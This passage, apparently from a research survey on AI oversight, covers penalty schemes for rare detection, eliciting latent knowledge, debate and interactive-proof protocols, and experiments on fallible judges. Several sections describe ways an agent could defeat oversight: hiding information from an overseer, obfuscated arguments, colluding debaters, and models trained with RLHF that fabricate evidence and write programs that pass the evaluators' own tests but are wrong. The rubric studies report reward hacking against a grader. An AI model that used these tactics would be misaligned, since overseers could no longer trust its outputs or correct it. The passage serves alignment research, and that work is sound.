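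The experimenter also gives the agent the conflicting aim of hiding the variable in the censored data so that its own decoding network can recover it. That network fully explains what the agent has hidden, since anyone who runs it can read the variable. The agent must give the overseer a copy of the network, but it chooses how much random noise to add to the copy first. Saunders expected the agent to find encodings that it could read easily and the overseer could not. The post proposes the experiment but reports no results. One reader replied that even a copy of the decoding network would not help the overseer much without further progress in understanding how such networks work internally.

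### Rare detection and a large penalty

The remaining proposal doesn't need the agent's cooperation. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders notes that an overseer who compares the essay with a few books picked at random will occasionally pick the one it was copied from. Saunders therefore makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, following the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment must be heavier when it is less certain.

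Take an overseer who catches one copy in a thousand. If an undetected copy earns 0.9 and a detected one loses *L* points, copying earns less than original work when

0.9 × 0.999 − *L* × 0.001 < 0.7, that is, when *L* > 199.1.

Saunders sets a stricter condition, that any action the agent knows to be forbidden should have a negative expected reward. This requires a penalty of about 899. The same method works in principle at any positive rate of detection. If the overseer compares each essay with one document drawn at random from a hundred million, the penalty must exceed about 20 million. In the oracle model, where the overseer would guess a single 64-bit string, the penalty must reach nearly 7 billion billion.

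To cover more than plagiarism, Saunders replaced the random books with random *advice*, meaning anything that might show the overseer that an action is worse than it looks. The advice could be a few locations in the agent's memory, or any string of text up to some length, so nobody has to decide in advance what form a report should take. Most random strings are gibberish, which the overseer can ignore, but Saunders noted that a few might persuade the overseer that a good action is forbidden. With penalties this large, even a very rare mistake like this can outweigh everything else.

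#### Agents that aren't sure they are innocent

The calculation assumes the agent knows whether it has copied. An agent that has not read the whole library might produce something close to a book it has never seen, and Saunders worked out how the scheme distorts such an agent's choices.

Suppose the penalty for plagiarism is 200, and the agent can write an essay about Shakespeare worth 0.7 or one about an obscure blog post worth 0.5. Because so many people have written about Shakespeare, the agent sees a 20% chance that it would unknowingly repeat an argument found in ten different books. Having ten books that contain the argument, rather than one, raises the chance of detection from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.4, which reduces the value of the Shakespeare essay to about 0.3. The agent therefore writes about the blog post, even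 though the user would have preferred Shakespeare.

An agent that is unsure which actions are forbidden also gains by choosing those that the overseer is unlikely to recognise as forbidden, which is nearly the opposite of what the overseer wants. If the overseer knew its chance of detecting a violation in each output, it could divide the penalty by that chance, and the expected penalty would depend only on how likely the output was to be forbidden. Saunders conceded that it is unrealistic to expect the overseer to know this. Dividing by a cautious underestimate would still deter the agent from actions it knows are forbidden, and would weaken its incentive to choose violations that are hard to detect.

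#### Can an agent learn from a penalty it never meets?

A critic of the proposal objected that the agent can learn from the penalty only if it receives it during training. An agent that has copied a thousand essays still has a 37% chance of never having been caught, and until it is caught, training rewards it for copying.

A larger penalty can make up for rarer detection in the average reward, but it also makes that average harder to learn. The number of examples a learner needs to estimate an average reward to within ε is roughly the variance of the reward divided by ε². With a penalty of 199 and one detection in a thousand, the variance is about 40, so the agent would have to copy about 4,000 times to know the average to within 0.1. If detection fell to one in a hundred million and the penalty rose to keep the average the same, the agent would have to copy about 400 million times.

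Saunders replied that an agent intelligent enough to correctly model how the overseer computes the reward can work out the expected value without ever suffering the penalty, just as people avoid crimes for which they have never gone to prison. The critic answered that a reinforcement learning agent gets its aims from training, so it cannot come to care about a penalty that is absent from training.

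Saunders also suggested showing the agent ready-made examples of plagiarism with the penalties attached. But the agent could learn either that all plagiarism is penalised or that only the methods in the examples are, since the examples fit both rules equally well. The main worry is plagiarism by new methods, which the examples cannot include.

Finally, Saunders suggested building an agent that separately estimates the overseer's score and the chance of detection, computes the expected reward from the two, and can ask about the chance of detection before it acts. This would answer the objection about sample size if the agent's estimates were good. Saunders had no exact specification but hoped to test the idea in a toy model.

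Economists have long studied how to get honest reports from people who would rather not give them. A common tool is the scoring rule, which pays forecasters according to how their forecasts turn out, but it works only if the truth eventually comes out. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) deals with the case in which the truth stays hidden unless someone checks, and combines penalties with limited and sometimes unreliable checks.

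*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) extends the revelation principle to designers who know less than the AI and fall further behind as it learns more during the task. If a complicated scheme can produce some outcome in equilibrium, so can a simpler one in which the AI does best by reporting truthfully and following instructions. A designer can therefore consider only these simpler schemes, though the theorem does not guarantee that any of them produces good work. It also assumes that the AI plays its best strategy, which is the point Saunders and the critic disagreed about.

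### What would it mean to know everything the agent knows?

All these schemes try to make the overseer as well informed as the agent about one output at a time. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define this goal, universality, exactly. An overseer is *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any simpler computation, whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that computation.

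We can ask the overseer what it believes. The agent may not answer honestly, or may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows several ways of inferring the agent's beliefs. If a chess program makes a certain move, we can assume that it is trying to win and ask what it must think of the position. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, we can say that it knows the number is prime. By this test, an essay-writing agent knows what is on a page of an old novel if a different page would have led it to write a different essay, even if it has no way of telling us what it knows.

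To compare two sets of beliefs, let 𝔼¹[*X*] and 𝔼²[*X*] be the overseer's and the agent's estimates of some quantity *X*, and let 𝔼 stand for your own expectations. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's, from your point of view, if for every *X* and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs

𝔼[*X* | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ].

The overseer dominates the agent if, knowing both of their estimates, you would still adopt the overseer's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that an essay is copied at 10%, and the agent's behaviour implies 95%. If learning the agent's figure would change your estimate at all, the overseer does not dominate. When the question is plagiarism, the agent's figure obviously should change your estimate.

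The definition depends on whose expectations 𝔼 represents. For example, Christiano wrote that a debate he judged might be universal from his own perspective, but a debate Alice judged could not be, unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. He regarded this as an artefact of the definition and hoped that somebody would find a better one.

No fixed overseer can dominate every possible agent, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the agent's complexity. One candidate reuses the Info function from 2016 without the parameter λ. It searches all possible pieces of advice for the one that an idealised hierarchy of people, each consulting others, finds most informative about a question. The hierarchy then uses that advice to answer the question. The search selects advice only for informativeness, so nothing pushes it toward concealment or toward work that is easy to explain.

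This works only if the search is perfect. Practical versions would have to replace the search with a trained system that can inspect the agent. Christiano thought none of those he listed would plausibly be universal without an additional mechanism.

### A reporter that says what a human would believe

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, recast the problem as training a system to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that protects a diamond. The AI that controls the vault's machinery includes a *predictor*, which forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast videos and approve the ones in which the diamond stays in place.

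Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. The videos look identical, so people approve both. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the picture correctly without in some sense representing the theft. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

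The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple situations, where people are certain of the answers, in the hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has represented into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that. Their answers agree on simple questions, but when a thief fools the camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is there.

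Training does not favour the direct translator and may favour the simulator. If people label a thousand training questions and get two wrong, a perfect translator is marked wrong on those two, while a simulator that reproduces both mistakes gets full marks. This matters mainly for systematic errors, because a simulator cannot predict random ones.

The same ambiguity arises when an agent reports its own plagiarism. Suppose developers reward an essay-writing agent for correctly saying whether it copied, but can check its answer only when the copying is obvious. The training is equally consistent with an agent that admits all its copying and one that admits only what a reader would have noticed.

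Christiano and colleagues tested proposals on paper as a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it yields the wrong reporter. In one method, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results truthfully. This rules out a reporter that simulates the average viewer, but not one that simulates the best conclusions a person could reach with unlimited patience. The latter would still miss a theft that relies on physics unknown to humans.

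The builder can answer by having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker then points out that training can give a predictor knowledge that would take far more resources to acquire as human-readable science. A network may learn to predict how proteins fold long before anyone can train one that explains the folding. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this gap remains even if debate and similar schemes work as intended.

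They then tried methods meant to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, such as preferring faster reporters. None worked in the worst case. Christiano still thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes for ideas that overcame every counterexample published by then. ARC found a new counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

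Several people suggested favouring reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer for a safe diamond and a well-hidden theft. But a reporter can also vary its answers by making up a different story that fits the video each time. An earlier proposal, *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, had a similar problem. It offered agents extra reward for varied outputs, but in the oracle model, a cheat who picks a new random *z* each time produces strings that look just as varied as honest ones.

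A more popular idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI finds its answers useful. This is close to rewarding Info(*r*), and the reporter can earn the reward with false answers by hiding useful information in their wording.

### Theory since 2025

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates the problem with a causal diagram. In its example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather. They can measure rainfall and temperature but not whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, and the AI may infer it from them, but the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly. An AI that reports its own best guess about the sun therefore gets no more reward than one that reports what the developers would guess.

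The argument applies to rewards computed from an agent's answers and the developers' observations. Honesty about the unobserved variable would have to come from something else, such as access to the agent's internal workings or a learning method that happens to favor honest reporters.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that relies on how models generalise. During training, the developers tell a language model how reliable the evaluation of each output is, across a range from weak to strong. In use, they tell it to expect an ideal evaluator. They hope the model has learned how the rewarded outputs change as evaluation improves, and can extend that pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training. But a human simulator would also extend the pattern, by predicting the judgements of a somewhat more careful human, and data from fallible evaluators cannot rule that out.

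ARC has moved away from questioning the agent. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which an ARC researcher speaks for himself rather than the organisation, describes the current plan. ARC aims to estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically by analysing its internal structure instead of sampling its behaviour, and then train the model to lower that estimate. If a model misbehaves once in a billion uses, a million tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. With an estimate derived from the model's structure, training could use the expected penalty for a rare offence even if the offence never occurred, which would answer the objection to Saunders's penalty.

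Inspecting the finished model may not reveal how it works. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. ARC therefore wants to follow the model throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Whatever the model learns would also go into the estimator, so the overseer would have the same information as the agent without having to ask for it.

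This rests on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that for any type of network there is a structural method of estimation that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has such a method for simple layered networks with random inputs. But trained networks are far from random, and the researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find their structure and use it in an estimator. Work on a related idea, checking whether an output looks good for the right reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture.

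## Theory: what debate and interactive proofs can guarantee

An overseer who cannot rely on the agent's report can still question the agent and check its answers. Computer scientists have studied how much such questioning can achieve since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier*, who has no reason to trust it, that a claim is true. A protocol is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It is *sound* if no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small, known probability.

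Suppose a prover claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about a billion steps. The verifier can instead draw a random list of a thousand zeros and ones, multiply the claimed product by it, and compare the result with what comes from multiplying the list by the second table and then by the first. The whole test takes about three million steps. If any number in the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product passes twenty such tests less than once in a million attempts.

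Interactive proofs exist for every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. But these proofs rely on a complete mathematical description of the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this is a problem for supervising AI, because some steps of the work involve asking a person for a judgement or looking something up on the web. The person or the web acts as an oracle, like the function in the earlier toy model, and the classical proofs do not work for computations that use an oracle.

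### One branch of the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) avoids this problem by adding a second AI that gains from exposing the first. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, both see the question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things. That debater wins, the other loses, and the result is their reward. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

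If Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, and a debater who changes the subject concedes. The debate follows one branch of a large tree of possible arguments, without going through the beaches and temperatures of every destination. That branch is evidence about the whole tree because each debater chose the strongest reply available. If there were a better objection to Alaska, Bob would have used it.

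Counting primes shows how much work this saves the judge. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her two figures must add up to her total, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime.

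In symbols, let H(*x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict after Alice submits *x* and Bob replies *y*. Alice can win if

there is an *x* such that for every *y*, H(*x*, *y*) = 1.

A judge who sees only *x* can correctly reward work that is easy to check once produced. If Bob replies, the judge can also correctly reward work whose defects Bob can point out. Irving and colleagues proved that, with more rounds and perfect play by the debaters, a judge with modest computing power can decide every problem in PSPACE. Unlike the classical proofs, this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle.

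The judge does not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and the three values involved in that step, which is about 33 bits for a computation of a billion steps.

All of this assumes that Bob can find the faulty step. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that whether this holds in a given setting could be tested only by experiment.

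### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on physics debates between humans. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error, although neither side knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater who claims it has none can pick some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but finding out which would be a step towards factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range that contains a factor, the honest one can only guess each time which part contains it.

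The physics arguments had the same structure but lacked the arithmetic that gave it away. The dishonest debater builds one by repeatedly picking a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and arguing that it supports the answer. After many steps, the argument rests on several substantial false claims that nobody has identified. The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

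A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps. A judge who checks one at random will find it correct every time if the argument is sound, and 99.9% of the time if it has one flaw. In the honest physics arguments Barnes and Christiano laid out, the debaters' confidence in any single step differed at most between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

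Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must either be short enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed many important decisions lack such an argument, because experts often know things from experience that they cannot break down into steps a layperson could check.

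One remedy is to have the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol that requires this, in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even with limited computing time. For a large program, however, the debaters must explain how and why every piece of the code works.

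### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets Bob express doubt without having to locate the error. The protocol dates from 2025. The paper's current version, from July 2026, corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. A debate then runs as follows:

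1. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
2. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the original claim and compares this with his earlier figure. Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of any discrepancy, and loses if she got it wrong.
3. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat the process with that one.
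4. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into eight subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1 in 8 chance of being false. Alice can only pick one at random, and since Bob's estimate matches the true odds, her bets earn her nothing on average. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim.

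Bob could abuse this freedom by casting slight doubt on every part of a sound argument. The protocol therefore protects honest arguments only if they are *stable*. A breakdown into subclaims has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, must be wrong. If a random quarter of the supporting studies is wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always overturned, so ρ is 4.

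If the debate goes *d* levels deep, the theorem makes two promises:

- An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose breakdown is stable earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Against any Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most P/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

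With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. One who is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.0023 plus η. Training therefore favours correct answers only if η is below about 0.0016. Halving η quadruples the bound on Bob's computation, and the bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round.

The second promise does not depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from a fragile argument. But an honest Alice may lose if her only arguments are fragile, even when both debaters know she is right.

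*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks up her claim, and Bob either picks a subclaim to pursue or wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Its example is a claim that holds if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob finds one about a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she says that 50 do, a single false entry may have created the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

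Under the new rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. The theorem for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to find a false subclaim if it can only put questions to human judgement and has no information about how the answers arise. A protocol can avoid this requirement only by using some further structure in the judgements.

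### Questioning one prover

Debate needs two equally capable models, and one of them must have an incentive to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, and their July 2026 protocols don't use a second model.

One protocol works for computations whose result would stay the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. The prover records every question and answer and sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from changing the list later. The prover then proves that the list leads to the claimed result, and the verifier checks some entries at random. If the computation tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the result can be false only if more than 1% of the entries are wrong, and 300 random checks would miss all of those less than 5% of the time.

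Another protocol drops this condition but requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at very few points, so one query at a random point will almost always expose a false list. Chen and colleagues note that any database, including a copy of the web, can in principle be put in this form. Both protocols also require the verifier to have a short description of the computation. This requirement is easier to meet for a fixed search program than for a person's sense of whether an essay is good.

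People also make mistakes when they check things. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for this in a model of a person questioning a single AI. Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and *c* the smallest chance that the person does it correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

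1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

A running score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this bound. A bound of one half doubles the score, and a bound of 0.9 raises it by about 11%. One failed check ends the review. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%, no matter how the AI adapts its answers.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the AI may answer poorly or the person may make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues calculate this for the multiplication test, using assumed human error rates. Five random tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. If the person spends the same total effort redoing the whole multiplication, the bound on accepting a wrong product rises to 6.2%, because people make more mistakes on a longer task.

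The other example is a conference schedule with J requirements, such as that no speaker has two talks at once. If the schedule violates only one requirement, checking one at random has only a 1/J chance of finding the violation.

### Can debaters learn to play this way?

A theorem about the best strategy does not show that training will find it. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs Bob's probabilities with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but does not give developers a way to build a model that follows it.

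*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters learn when they do not know in advance how the judge decides. They get one verdict per question and never see the true answer. In some cases, debaters who try to defeat each other cannot learn the right answers, but debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge accepts learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

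The judge's errors can also multiply. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge errs *k* times. With *d* = 10, a judge who is wrong about 1% of questions could leave the debaters wrong about roughly 10%. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, a learner's error rate can eventually fall to that of the labels.

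### A copied essay before a judge

The examples in these papers come from software, schedules and drug studies, so applying the results to plagiarism requires inference. In the first case, an honest Alice has to prove that her essay is original. She claims that no document in a library of 2²⁷, or about 134 million, is its source. She can split this into a claim about each half of the library and keep splitting until she reaches single documents after 27 splits. Each split has ρ = 2, since a source in either half would refute her. Prover-estimator debate then guarantees her an average reward of 1/2²⁸, about four billionths of a point, which is far too little to train on.

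The other protocols do not help her. If she splits the library into many parts at once, Bob can win under Li and colleagues' rules by showing that her argument is too sensitive, even though the essay is original. The random spot checks of Chen and colleagues fail because a single hidden source changes the answer. For the same reason, a person checking documents at random would need about 400 million passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a copy to 5%, which is more work than reading the library once.

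Their polynomial protocol could in principle verify that a search program found no match. A trusted party would have to hold the library in the required form, and the program would have to recognise copying. Programs can compare wording, but nobody has written down a procedure for deciding whether one author took an idea from another.

Pointing to the source is a short proof that an essay was copied, but there is no such short proof that an essay is original, so debate works better if Bob has to prove the copying. Alice submits the essay, and Bob wins if he names a source that convinces the judge. This is the two-move game from 2018, with the essay as *x* and the source as *y*. Bob searches for the source, and the judge only has to compare two texts.

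If Bob names no source, the judge has to treat the essay as original, and how reliable that verdict is depends on how often Bob finds the source of a copied essay. Suppose 20% of all essays are copies. If Bob finds the source of 90% of them, only about 2.4% of the essays he lets through are copies. If he finds the source of 10%, about 18% of the essays he lets through are copies, which is only slightly below the 20% without him.

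Deterring plagiarism is easier than certifying originality. At the scores used earlier, Bob has to expose only 22% of copies. Mistaken convictions raise this figure. If Bob persuades the judge to condemn one original essay in ten over a chance resemblance, the average score for original work falls from 0.7 to 0.63, and he has to expose more than 30% of copies.

Bob could also win by forging an older text that resembles the essay. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge pieces of a larger body of material, but only if the debaters cannot fake them. For plagiarism, the judge would need a dated archive that neither debater can alter.

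#### When the opponent cannot find the source

If Bob is trained on the same texts as Alice, he may recognise a passage that no human judge would, but he does not know what she did with those texts. In the oracle model, an equally capable Bob would still have to try up to 2⁶⁴ values of her secret string *z*. He may be sure that she cheated but unable to prove it, as with an obfuscated argument. Training also favours the kinds of copying that Bob misses, so his success rate on ordinary plagiarism would overstate his success against a trained Alice.

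Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. If Alice's activations contained *z* or the title of the book, Bob could use that as his certificate.

#### When both gain by silence

In a zero-sum game, Bob gains from every copied source he can name. If the developers also reward him for the quality of Alice's essay, exposing her lowers that part of his reward. Irving and colleagues warned that even a shared bonus for honesty would let the debaters agree on the same lies. A zero-sum contest between two essays has a similar weakness, because if both debaters copied the same book and the judge would disqualify both, neither gains by mentioning it. Giving Bob no essay of his own avoids this problem.

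Bob may also stay silent because he is out of practice. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. If Bob sees only original essays for a long time, he may stop searching for plagiarism. Keeping older, dishonest versions of Alice among his opponents might prevent this. Honest debaters can still pursue hidden aims by passing on information through the transcript, a risk that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses.

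#### When "borrowed" is itself in dispute

Suppose Bob produces an older essay with the same argument in different words. Alice may first say that she never used it, then say that she took only what everyone in the field knows. Barnes and Christiano call their remedy for such shifts *cross-examination*. The developers save a copy of Alice each time she makes a statement, and Bob can later ask that copy what she meant. Since the copy has not seen the rest of the debate, it cannot adjust its answer to match her current defence, and Bob can show the judge any contradiction between the two.

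Cross-examination can establish what Alice claims, but the judge still has to decide how much resemblance counts as borrowing. If the judge excuses any reworded argument, Alice will learn to reword other people's arguments, no matter how many sources Bob finds.

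## Experiments: what systems learn from a judge who can be fooled

If the theory is right, an agent trained on a fallible overseer's scores will learn to produce whatever the overseer cannot tell from good work. To test this, researchers need tasks where they know the truth and the overseer does not. They can then train an agent on the overseer's scores and check whether the true quality of its work rises with them.

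### People with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this test with human judges on two tasks. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers had an answer key for both tasks. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit, and an average of about 34 tests per problem checked the programs.

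The training rewards did not use the answer key. For the reading task, one reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another was trained on the preferences of chatbot users. For programming, Wen and colleagues observed that their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average when checking programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

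After the model's training, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
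| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

A control run suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on the answer key instead, correctness did improve, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

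The trained model still invented evidence for wrong answers, but the evidence was more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs became harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote.

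The three-minute limit matters because 5,000 tokens take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so the evaluators could not have read the whole passage. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an overseer who lacks information, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if the evaluators had several hours. The models were also small by later standards, with about seven billion parameters each.

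Most later studies replace the human evaluators with other AI models, which makes it affordable to measure the gap throughout training.

### Training against a checklist

For tasks without an answer key, developers now often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one particular task. A model checks an output against the list, and the reward depends on how many criteria it meets. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this method to train a model to write research plans:

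1. A language model reads a published paper and extracts a research goal, a reference solution and a rubric for judging plans. A second model cuts the rubric to ten items.
2. The agent, a model called Qwen-3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans for it.
3. A frozen copy of the same model, as it was before training, grades each plan with the rubric in front of it. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.
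4. Each plan receives the reward

 (items satisfied ÷ items in the rubric) − penalty,

 where the penalty is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or ignores the required format, and 0 otherwise.
5. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for the eight plans and makes the above-average plans more likely.

A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. The agent and the grader start out equally capable, but the grader has information the agent lacks, which reverses the situation Christiano worried about. However, the grader has this advantage only for the items on the list.

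The grader's scores rose throughout training. Goel and colleagues also had the plans scored by Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model that was not used to compute the reward, and its scores diverged from the grader's at about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the grader. On cost and effort, the grader's scores rose while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell.

Goel and colleagues therefore used the trained model from step 100. They asked 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's for 100 research goals, allowing 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. But they usually found the untrained model's plans more feasible and somewhat clearer.

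This qualifies Wen and colleagues' result. Training on an imperfect judge can produce better work, even as judged by experts who take their time, if the developers stop early enough. But Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to tell when to stop, and they point out that developers of the strongest models don't have a stronger one to use.

### Wrong ticks and missing boxes

A judge grading answers against a checklist may give credit for an item the answer doesn't satisfy, or may grade every item correctly on a list that omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three leading models from different companies check the results.

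Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured the share of these credits that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, the share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end all three checkers rejected most of what the agent appeared to be learning. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

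The same difference appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations. The agent with the weak judge peaked at a score of 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its reward was still rising. The agent with the strong judge had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

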